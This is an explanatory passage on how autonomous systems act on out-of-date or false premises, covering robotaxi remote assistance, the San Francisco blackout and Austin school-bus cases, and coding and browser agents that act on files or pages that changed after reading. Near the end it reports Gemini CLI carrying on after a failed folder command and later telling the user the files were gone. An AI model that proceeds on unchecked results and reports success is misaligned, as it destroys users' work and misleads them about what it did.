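It would have helped less in the other cases. Crews at the Zoox fire had not yet put out cones, let alone published a record, and the traffic break on Interstate 280 was a response to debris. Waymo's June remedy also included better identification of planned zones, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

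The opposing view is that a driver has to cope with whatever is on the road, announced or not. Human drivers rarely read closure feeds, and they manage with signs and cones. California's regulation largely reflects this view. A company must certify that its system can detect and respond to roadway situations in compliance with the traffic laws, and the regulation makes no exception for unannounced closures.

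But that is only an argument against relying solely on notices. It is harder to say how much a feed would reduce the danger, because that depends on how often cars fail at unlisted closures as well as on how many closures the feed lists. Unlisted closures include emergency repairs and traffic breaks, which tend to have the fewest signs, so cars may fail at them more often. Suppose a feed lists nine closures out of ten, but the unlisted ones cause six of every ten failures. Even perfect use of the feed would then prevent only four of those ten failures.

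A feed can also hide how poorly cars recognize closures. Cars that avoid planned closures will enter fewer of them, and the company's record will improve even if the cars are no better at recognizing a row of cones. A regulator would have to test the cars at closures not listed in the company's software to find out whether they can recognize one on their own.

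## Asking a remote human

A road closure feed lists only reported closures. A self-driving car that comes upon an unlisted row of cones can still ask a person what they mean. That person works in an operations center, possibly on another continent, and views the scene through the car's cameras.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Their replies describe the practice in unusual detail, although each company had a reason to understate the human's role.

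### From question to answer

The vehicle's software normally starts the exchange. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when one of Aurora's driverless trucks asks for help. Motional's letter describes a robotaxi that meets unfamiliar traffic controls near a pickup point. The car stops and sends a remote human agent its view of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.

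Zoox's remote human agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned actions. Waymo's agents handle anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They also help after crashes. When a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

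The remote agent depends on the car's sensors, so smoke that hides a fire engine from the car will hide it from the agent too. But the agent understands the scene better. For example, someone who has sat through a traffic break could explain why a row of patrol cars is holding back traffic when the freeway ahead is empty.

All seven companies claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Six also wrote that the software always keeps control of the car, whereas Tesla allows its agents to take over briefly. The table shows what each company's agents can do and how long a message takes to travel one way between car and agent. Its data come partly from the companies' letters and partly from later correspondence with Markey's staff.

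| Company | What the agent can do | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
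| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 from U.S. centers, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Worst case 333 |

Waymo also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

A car moving at 30 miles per hour covers about three and a half meters in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a lot to someone steering from a distance, but much less to someone telling a stopped car whether a lane is closed. The agent usually takes longer than that to think. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer, including both the delay and the thinking, at "a matter of seconds". That average describes ordinary days, when an agent is free to respond.

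### How often cars ask

About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software performs, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

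The staffing figures roughly limit how often the cars can ask for help. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, the agents could answer at most one request for every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be much lower, because agents need spare time to respond quickly and some of their tasks have nothing to do with driving.

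Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. But requests will also fall if software becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. To tell whether a decline reflects better software, a regulator would need to know how often the cars made mistakes without requesting help.

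### When a question is worth the wait

A car should ask when the expected gain from an answer exceeds the cost of waiting for it. Suppose a lane is closed with probability $p$, entering a closed lane counts as a loss of 1,000, and a detour counts as a loss of 50. Without help, the car picks whichever choice has the lower expected loss. If the agent is always right, the car takes the detour only when the lane really is closed. The gain from asking is therefore

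$$G(p) = \min(1000p,\ 50) - 50p$$

| Probability of closure | Expected loss without an answer | Expected loss with an answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 67% | 50 | 33.5 | 16.5 |

The gain from asking is largest at 5 percent, where the car's two options are equally good. If the penalty for waiting is 10, asking is worthwhile when the probability is between about 1 and 80 percent. If the agents are busy and the penalty rises to 40, the range shrinks to about 4 to 20 percent. Cars should therefore ask less often as the line gets longer.

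The rule fails when the car's software assigns a high probability to an expired premise. If a crew has closed the lane but the software puts the chance of a closure at 0.1 percent, the calculated gain is less than 1, and the car drives on without asking. An answer would have been worth far more, but the software calculates the answer's value from the same wrong estimate.

The cars that NHTSA described as continuing at speed through closed freeway work zones may be examples, since they don't seem to have been waiting for advice. Waymo has not disclosed whether any of them asked for help.

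According to Waymo's letter, its cars may send a request to a remote human about an ambiguous situation "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". A rule such as "ask at a dark traffic signal" can trigger a request even when the software is already fairly confident about what to do. But the software must still recognize the kind of situation the rule covers. If it classifies a row of cones as scattered objects beside an open lane, a rule about closed lanes won't apply.

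Waymo's agents don't continuously watch the cars, so they are unlikely to catch the mistake themselves, but a passenger might. The passenger in the Waymo that drove through cones in May knew that something was wrong, and Tesla's agents also respond when a rider asks for help. However, robotaxis often travel empty between trips, with no passenger to notice a mistake.

### Predicting one's own failure

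Another way to prompt a question is to train a separate program to predict when the driving software will fail. In 2020, Christopher Kuhn and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich trained a neural network to do this, using three years of data from BMW research vehicles. The network learned from the seconds before disengagements, the moments when automated driving ended and a human had to take over. It predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80 percent accuracy.

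The predictor learned from what happened to the car, so it could in principle raise an alarm even when the driving software was confident. But if the drivers never noticed a kind of mistake, the training data would contain no example of it.

An accuracy of 80 percent would also produce many unnecessary questions. Suppose one stretch of driving in a thousand leads to a failure, and the predictor catches 80 percent of those stretches but also raises an alarm on 20 percent of the others. Only about one alarm in 250 would precede a failure. It might be reasonable for a car to slow down a little at each alarm, but sending every alarm to a staff of 70 agents would overwhelm them.

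In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The robot uses its own confidence to decide when to ask a person for help. For example, if someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which one they mean.

KnowNo decides when to ask for help using *conformal prediction*, which sets a confidence threshold from practice scenes where the right option is known. Suppose engineers have 99 practice scenes and want the robot to keep the right option at least 90 percent of the time. They list the model's confidence in the right option for each scene and use the tenth-lowest value as the threshold. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks for help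 otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If a car gives 0.55 to "these cones close the lane" and 0.35 to "these cones are stored equipment", it keeps both options and asks a human. If it gives 0.97 to "the lane is open", it keeps only that option and drives on. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo reached the chosen success rate with 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods they compared it with.

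The 90 percent guarantee holds on average across scenes like those in the practice set. If one lane in a hundred is closed, a car could confidently misjudge every closed lane and still be right 99 percent of the time. Engineers could set a separate threshold for closed lanes, but they would need enough examples, and new kinds of closures might not resemble them. These methods therefore help most when the software is already uncertain.

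### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars detected that the premise of working signals had expired. Their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases it also asked a remote human to confirm that the car should go.

The cars detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the cars had no notable trouble with them early on. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and human agents took longer to answer. Because the cars were designed to wait for an answer, some stayed at the intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

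Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In the affected area, 829 cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. Not all of those stops involved a dark signal, but even if they had, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have included one. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand.

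These totals don't show how long the cars blocked traffic, which Waymo declined to disclose at a city hearing in March. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stopped Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. The agency identified 42 separate reports about driverless cars from that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., when Waymo had stopped offering rides but still had cars on the street.

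Dispatchers trying to get cars moved also had to wait for a human. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Dispatchers had already had trouble during an emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls and spent a total of 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response.

Soon after the blackout, law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connections, that they might have rejected everything the agents proposed, or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests poorly. Waymo later attributed the delays to a backlog, which supports the last explanation. Lightsource reported speculation by people in the industry that poor cell service had contributed, but Waymo did not mention this to the commission.

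Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and did not think the cars' software had failed. He is right insofar as the cars recognized the dark signals and could cross the intersections. But their software also made them wait for a confirmation they often did not need, and it had no suitable response when the confirmation was late.

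Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and it acknowledged afterward that they needed to match its current scale. The design depended on the premise that an agent would answer promptly, which was true for a small fleet and during smaller outages but stopped being true that evening. The decision to keep offering rides also depended on a forecast of when power would return. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo suspended service around the time it became clear that the utility's estimates were too optimistic.

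### How a line of requests grows

Suppose 70 remote human agents each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 160 arrive every minute, the line grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting. A car that joins the line at that point will wait nearly a minute and a half before an agent looks at its request.

The line would keep growing until requests slowed or so many cars were waiting that few were left to ask. If requests fell to 100 a minute after the first ten minutes, the agents would need another five minutes to clear the backlog.

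A small increase in answer time can overload the system. Suppose 100 requests arrive each minute, which the agents can handle comfortably. If gridlock makes the scenes harder to interpret and each answer takes 45 seconds, the agents can answer only 93 a minute, and the line starts to grow. Waiting cars can also create more requests, because a car stopped in an intersection blocks others, whose software may then request help getting around it. Smith described robotaxis blocking one another during the blackout, and warned that poor handling of requests could make delays compound beyond what a shortage of agents would cause.

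Averages are a poor guide to staffing, as they are to scheduling checks, because one event can make the same premise expire for many cars at once. If cars ask for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked truck on one street and a fallen branch on another, their requests largely even out. With an average of 100 independent requests a minute, the count typically varies by about 10, and ten minutes in a row above 140 would be extraordinarily unlikely. But in a power cut, the premise that the traffic signals work expires across a whole district. If 800 cars each ask one question at the same moment, 70 agents need almost six minutes to answer them, and the cars will ask again when they reach the next dark signal.

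Doubling the number of agents would halve that time, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Avoiding asking the same question 800 times is cheaper. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there make fewer requests about dark signals. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain of Waymo says that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out" for help. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests, and SFCTA reports that the company now has a form of triage for operational problems.

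These changes fit a blackout because the same answer works at nearly every dark intersection. After an earthquake, one message to the fleet could not describe every street, because one might be covered in rubble, the next flooded by a broken water main, and a third clear. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

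### A wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an encounter between an empty Waymo and a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it.

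The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a U.S. driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither is a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan, not at one of the overseas centers where agents hold local licenses, and the usual delay from Waymo's U.S. centers is a small fraction of a second. The agent may have had a poor view or looked too quickly. The wording may also have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals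 were off.

The car could have treated the answer as evidence instead of as a decision. Suppose its software was 90 percent sure that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly one time in 50. The odds of active signals were 9 to 1 before the answer, and a "No" divides them by 49, which leaves a probability of about 16 percent. That is far too high for the car to drive past children who may be crossing the street, when it could easily wait a few more seconds or ask a second agent.

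The NTSB is still investigating and has added another Austin incident, from March 25, Talk1370 reports. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA is also examining whether Waymo's school-bus recall fixed the defect. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles on November 6, 2026, and that most of the incidents behind it happened after Waymo had finished updating its software.

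### Would the car reject bad advice?

The Austin car followed bad advice even though Waymo's software can reject suggestions. The companies' assurances are more convincing when the software can check the advice against something its sensors measure directly. If a remote agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. Waymo gives an example of a car doing this.

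In Austin, the car asked the agent to confirm a fact, and the agent answered. The path past the bus may have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong with it. If the car could always tell when such an answer was false, it wouldn't have needed to ask. It can still compare the answer with its own evidence, as in the calculation above, but a car that rejects answers too readily gets no benefit from having an agent and may stay where it is.

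Bad advice can also leave a car stuck. In May 2021, a driverless Waymo carrying a passenger stopped at a turn in Chandler, Arizona, where cones closed off a lane, and requested remote help. Waymo later acknowledged that its remote team gave incorrect guidance, which made it hard for the car to get back to its route. The car blocked traffic, and when a roadside crew arrived to take over, it drove off and got stuck again farther on. A worker then drove it to the destination.

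Individually safe instructions could have produced the bad result in Chandler. A car that checks each suggestion only for an immediate collision could accept a safe move into a place it can't easily leave. The car's departure also defeated the crew's plan, which assumed the car would stay where it was. A car waiting for a crew should therefore stay in place until the crew arrives, or at least notify the crew before it moves.

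An agent's correct answer can also become wrong before the car uses it. Suppose a road worker's sign reads SLOW in the image, and the agent tells the car to go. By the time the answer arrives, the worker may have turned the sign to STOP. Zoox maintains in its letter that its robotaxis would not act on guidance based on outdated images if it conflicted with reality. That is plausible if the software can read the sign, but not if it asked the agent because it couldn't read the sign.

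One safeguard is to give each answer an expiry time. In its letter, May Mobility mentions controls that prevent its system from executing expired commands. An answer about the road worker's sign might sensibly expire after a few seconds, while an answer that a broken-down truck won't move could stay valid much longer.

The companies could test their claim by giving cars wrong answers in simulation or on a closed track. They would need to report results for unsafe paths and false facts separately, since a car that rejected every unsafe path might still accept most of the false facts. Waymo reports that it checks every software release to confirm that the system performs as designed, but it has not published a rejection rate.

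### When no answer comes

The letters describe what the vehicles do if the connection fails. A Waymo can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Nuro's vehicles enter a safe state automatically. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, and the company can send somebody to help. If an Aurora truck gets no answer, "for whatever reason", it would do something like pull off the freeway.

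As far as Waymo's account shows, most of the waiting cars in San Francisco were still connected, but their requests were in a long line. A fallback that starts only when the connection drops won't help a car that is connected but still waiting for an answer.

A time limit on waiting would cover both cases. Suppose a car at a dark signal estimates a 0.5 percent chance that crossing would be a serious mistake, and counts that mistake as a loss of 1,000. An answer can then reduce the expected loss by at most 5. If blocking the intersection adds a loss of 1 every ten seconds, the car should wait only if it expects an answer within 50 seconds. Otherwise it should treat the signal as a four-way stop and cross when its turn comes. The car therefore needs an estimate of the remaining wait, which the company could send as soon as the car joins the queue for a remote human.

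While a question about a school bus goes unanswered, the car should keep waiting, because driving on could kill a child and the bus will usually leave soon. The right fallback depends on the kind of question, so engineers have to choose one for each kind in advance.

Pulling over also depends on the premise that there is somewhere to stop. In gridlock, a car may be unable to reach the curb, and hundreds of cars trying to park at once will compete for the same spaces. According to Smith, if a car waits for help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in Level 3, the category for systems that need a person ready to take over. On that view, a robotaxi qualifies for Level 4 only if, when no one responds, it can continue safely on its own or stop somewhere that doesn't put others at risk.

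## Software agents: when files and pages change between reading and acting

At 10:00 a coding agent reads a settings file and starts working out a change to one line. At 10:01 a colleague corrects a database address elsewhere in the same file and saves it. At 10:02 the agent overwrites the whole file with its own version, which contains the new line but the old address, so the colleague's correction is lost. No error appears, and the agent correctly reports that its own change succeeded.

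The agent's premise that the file still contained what it had read expired at 10:01, during a two-minute check-to-use gap. Security researchers call such a gap "time of check to time of use", and attackers can exploit it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, in which a program checks that a file is safe to use and then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. Operating systems let a program avoid this by opening the file first and doing everything else through the open file, so that changing what the name points to has no effect.

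### Why a language model widens the gap

An ordinary program often acts within milliseconds of checking, but a language-model agent has to run the model on what it has read before it can act. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action over ten desktop tasks. A coding agent may read and plan for much longer before it writes.

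If colleagues save a file once an hour on average, at random moments, the chance that it changes between reading and acting is about three in a million for a gap of ten milliseconds and 3.3 percent for a gap of two minutes. Agents also search whole folders for context. If an agent has read 30 files and each changes once every ten hours on average, there is a 9.5 percent chance that at least one changes within two minutes.

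More careful reasoning can therefore make an agent's information older. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, tested agents on a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one task, the agent has to message several colleagues and order a cab if nobody has answered after three minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on long sequences of actions when it reasoned more, and worse on tasks with deadlines:

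| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Long sequences of actions | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues removed the model's response time from the clock, its score on the deadline tasks rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent, so slowness explained the failures on about a third of those tasks and other difficulties explained the rest. GPT-5 at the high setting also had the best overall score, 42.1 percent. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists no submission after September 2025, so these scores reflect models that are more than a year old. Gaia2 notifies agents of important events by default, which makes it a better test of speed than of noticing silent changes.

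Many tests pause the world while the model thinks, which hides the problem. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) points out that scores from games that pause may not predict how a model plays when the game keeps moving. It proposes that a slow model write guidance between games for a fast model that plays them, so the long thinking happens when nothing is changing.

### Refusing an out-of-date write

The program that stores the file can prevent the lost correction by keeping a version number and raising it by one at every save:

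1. The agent reads the file and receives its version number, 7.
2. The colleague saves a correction, and the number becomes 8.
3. The agent sends its new text along with the number 7.
4. The storage program compares 7 with 8 and refuses the write.
5. The agent reads the file again and redoes its change on the current text.

The storage program has to compare the numbers and write in one indivisible step. If the agent compares them itself and then writes, the colleague can still save in between, although the gap is now a few milliseconds instead of two minutes.

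In 1981 H. T. Kung and John Robinson proposed this approach for databases and called it *optimistic concurrency control*. A transaction reads data and prepares its changes privately. Before the changes take effect, the database checks whether another transaction has altered anything the first one read. If so, the first transaction starts again. The method is optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare enough that occasional restarts take less time than making every transaction wait.

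Web servers offer a similar check. A server can attach a short label, called an entity tag, to each version of a record. A program that wants to replace the record sends the tag back in a header named If-Match. If the record's tag has changed, the server rejects the update and returns error code 412, "Precondition Failed". A program that omits the header will usually overwrite the current version, unless the server requires the header.

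Some systems compare contents instead of version numbers, often using a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. This fails if a value changes and then changes back. Suppose a one-word file shows whether anyone is installing new software on a server. An agent reads "free" at 10:00 and tests the software that is running. At 10:01 a second agent sets the word to "busy", installs a new release and sets it back to "free". At 10:02 the first agent compares the contents, finds "free" and acts on test results for software that has been replaced. The file's version number would have gone from 7 to 9, so the agent could have detected the change by comparing version numbers.

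If the colleague had undone the correction before 10:02, the agent's write would have destroyed nothing, but a version number check would still have refused it. Comparing the settings file's contents would work better in that case. Comparing contents is enough when only the current value matters, but checking a premise about what has happened since the last check requires a version number. The numbering must also never restart, for example when someone deletes a file and creates another with the same name.

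### Checking everything the agent read

Checking only the file being written doesn't protect an agent from changes in other files. For example, an agent may write a call to a function while a colleague renames that function in another file. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, which records the version of every file an agent has read and refuses a write if any of them has changed. STORM then sends the agent the current text of the target file, the differences since the agent last read it and a list of the other files that changed. It also briefly reserves the target file for that agent, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's work.

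Liu and colleagues had several agents fill in missing code in 16 software libraries. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, STORM's agents passed an average of 82.5 percent of each library's tests. Agents that worked in separate copies and merged them at the end passed 63.8 percent, and a single agent passed 66.4 percent. With two other models, STORM beat the separate copies on this measure but came slightly behind the single agent. STORM's agents also left comments explaining what their code was for, so the version check may not account for the whole gain.

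A lock prevents the conflict instead of detecting it. The agent locks the file before reading it, and everyone else waits until it finishes writing. That works well if the wait lasts milliseconds, but an agent may hold the lock for minutes while it thinks. If two agents each lock a file that the other needs, neither can continue until something breaks the deadlock. Giving the lock an expiry time, as with the leases on stored files, at least stops a crashed agent from blocking the others forever.

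*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested locks and optimistic control on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. Without coordination, agents passed only 13 percent of runs. With locks, agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run, and working in parallel was only 4 percent faster than running one agent at a time. With optimistic control, agents restarted 0.95 times per run, which made them slower than working one at a time and nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

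One case from their tests shows how hard the conflicts can be to find. A faulty release had left three services running a bad version. Agent A listed the services to repair. Agent B then read which version one of them was running and created a trial copy with the same version. Agent A repaired the three services on its list, which didn't include the new copy. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version and was ready to receive users' traffic later.

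The two agents never wrote to the same service, so giving each its own services to change would not have helped. The list was out of date by the time Agent A made its repairs, so checking everything Agent A had read would have helped if the list had a version number. But Agent B's information was still correct when it created the copy. The premise expired about two seconds later, so no check at the moment of writing could have caught it.

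CoAgent notifies an agent when something it has read changes, even after the agent has acted on it. The agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it. If two writes took effect in the wrong order, the runtime reverses them using an undo operation that each tool registered in advance. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and its correctness was within 5 percent of that baseline. The method relies on the model's judgment, though, and in 5 percent of trials a cheap model misjudged whether a notice was relevant.

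### What a current coding agent does

Anthropic's *Tools reference* documents how the coding agent Claude Code handles a file that has changed on disk since the model read it. Its Edit tool replaces one exact passage with another. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code rejected any edit to such a file. It now allows the edit if the passage to be replaced still matches the file exactly and unambiguously, and notes in the result that the file has other changes.

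This removes many false alarms. Because Edit changes only the matching passage, the colleague's new database address would have survived. But the tool compares only that passage. Suppose the agent wants to raise a waiting time from 30 seconds to 60, and a colleague has just changed the unit at the top of the file to milliseconds and adjusted most of the values. If the colleague missed the line with the 30, the edit succeeds and the program waits 60 milliseconds. The note gives the agent a reason to reread the file, but only after the edit.

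The Write tool replaces a whole file, which is how the colleague's correction disappeared in the opening example. In its entry for Write, Anthropic specifies when the model must have read the file first but mentions no check for changes made after that read. Newer models can overwrite some files without having read them in the session. Anthropic directs the model to use Edit for partial changes, which avoids most of the danger if the model complies.

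finisky, in *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, describes two checks in an older version of Edit. The first compares the file's modification time with the time of the last read, before Claude Code asks the user to approve the edit. A single check at that point would leave another gap, since the user may take several minutes to answer.

A refusal helps only if the agent then rereads the file instead of retrying the same edit. Even rereading can return stale information. Claude Code's web fetch tool caches each response for 15 minutes by default, so an agent that fetches a price again five minutes later may get the old price and conclude that the price hasn't changed.

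### How often agents' plans contain a gap

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong read the reference solutions to 66 tasks from an existing benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 56 of the tasks, the solution reads something and later acts as though it were still true. They did not stage any changes, so the count measures how many tasks are exposed to a change, not how often a change would do harm.

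Researchers tried three defenses on an agent built with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checking and acting reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences the agent produced. The third defense merged each risky pair into one tool, so that the model didn't run between the two calls, which cut the average gap between checking and acting from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

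Merging works when a program can make the decision between reading and acting, such as booking a time slot if it is free, but not when the model has to interpret what it has read, such as judging whether an email is urgent enough to cancel a meeting. The merged calls are still two calls, so someone can change the calendar in the remaining 0.07 seconds between them unless the calendar program refuses conflicting bookings.

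Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent with all three defenses, a difference of about three runs over 66 tasks. The 12 percent is also hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. A monitor that catches 14 percent of 55 plans would flag about 12 percent of the tasks, so the figure may include only the cases that the monitor detected. The reduction in the gap is more convincing.

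Few others have studied the problem. A survey of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), placed only two papers in this category, and the second was about browsers.

### Pages that change under the cursor

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, using nine artificial pages and five real websites. Every agent failed on at least one of three kinds of change:

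- **Layout:** an advertisement loads over the link that the agent is about to click.
- **Data:** the user allows up to \$600 for a ticket, and the price rises from \$500 to \$700 while the model is deciding.
- **Expiry:** a one-time password runs out before the agent submits it, and may do so again on every retry.

Agents that click at screen coordinates are vulnerable to layout changes, since an advertisement may now occupy the point where a link used to be. Agents that select a link by its identity in the page's code often avoid this problem, because the click either reaches the right link or fails. But this method doesn't protect them from a change in ticket price, because the "Buy" button is still the right button.

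As a defense, Jiang and colleagues have the browser log changes to the page while the model plans. Just before the agent acts, a program checks the log. If it finds any entry, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The program ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background color, but on a page with a live news ticker it could cancel nearly every action.

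In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) use a small model to separate the changes that matter from those that don't. It monitors the screen while the large model reasons, and checks a fixed set of conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent is about to click is still there. Depending on the results, the runtime can interrupt the large model's reasoning or cancel its action. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, this raised the success rate from 39.5 to 44.2 percent, which is only about two more tasks, so the benefit could be partly chance. On 100 desktop tasks, the success rate hardly changed, but the time spent outside the model's reasoning fell by a third because the agent no longer waited a fixed time after each action. A monitor that checks for dialogs and missing buttons might still miss a new price next to an unchanged button.

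### Reminding the agent or showing it the new value

An agent can also close most of the gap by looking again just before it acts. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested whether newer models do this without a notice. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment that fits the user's calendar. After it has viewed the list of sessions, the booking site silently moves one session to another location. The agent can reopen the list at any time. Claude Opus 5 completed the following numbers of tasks:

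| What the site shows before the agent confirms | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify, with a link to the list | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, with the current location | 15 of 16 |

The reminder made little difference even though the answer was one click away. In a second task, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the policy's payment limit changes after the agent reads it. Opus 5 looked up the limit again without help and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right without help, and nine when the site displayed the current policy before approval. The same display raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from none to five.

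The wording of the tasks may explain part of Opus 5's improvement. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contained no such hint that the information could change. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only 10 or 16 cases. After a correction for all the tests in the study, the gain from displaying the clinic's new location is statistically significant, but the gain for Sonnet 5 isn't.

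These results support having ordinary code fetch the current value and show it to the model before every important action. STORM does something similar by including the current text in its refusals.

### The folder that didn't exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move the files from some programming experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. Slashdot reports that Gupta couldn't find the folder on his desktop, and that after several searches the agent wrote that the files were gone.

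The damage came from how Windows treats a missing destination folder, as Gupta's analysis in the AI Incident Database explains. The move command puts a file inside the destination folder if it exists, but otherwise renames the file to the name the folder would have had. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the previous one, until only the last file was left.

The premise that the folder existed was false from the start rather than expired, like the map entry that showed a footbridge as a road bridge, so monitoring the disk for changes would not have revealed the error.

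*Reading back*, or looking at the result of an action before relying on it, would have caught the error. Listing the desktop after the first command would have shown that there was no folder. Listing it after the first move would have been even better, because that also covers the case in which the agent creates the folder and someone then deletes it. At that point the first file would have had the wrong name, but its contents would still have been intact, because the loss began with the second move.

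Reading a file back after writing to it can miss a lost change that a version check would catch. If the coding agent had reread the settings file at 10:03, it would have found the text it had written and no trace of the colleague's correction. To discover the loss, it would have needed a record of the file as it was just before the write.

### What software can do that a road can't

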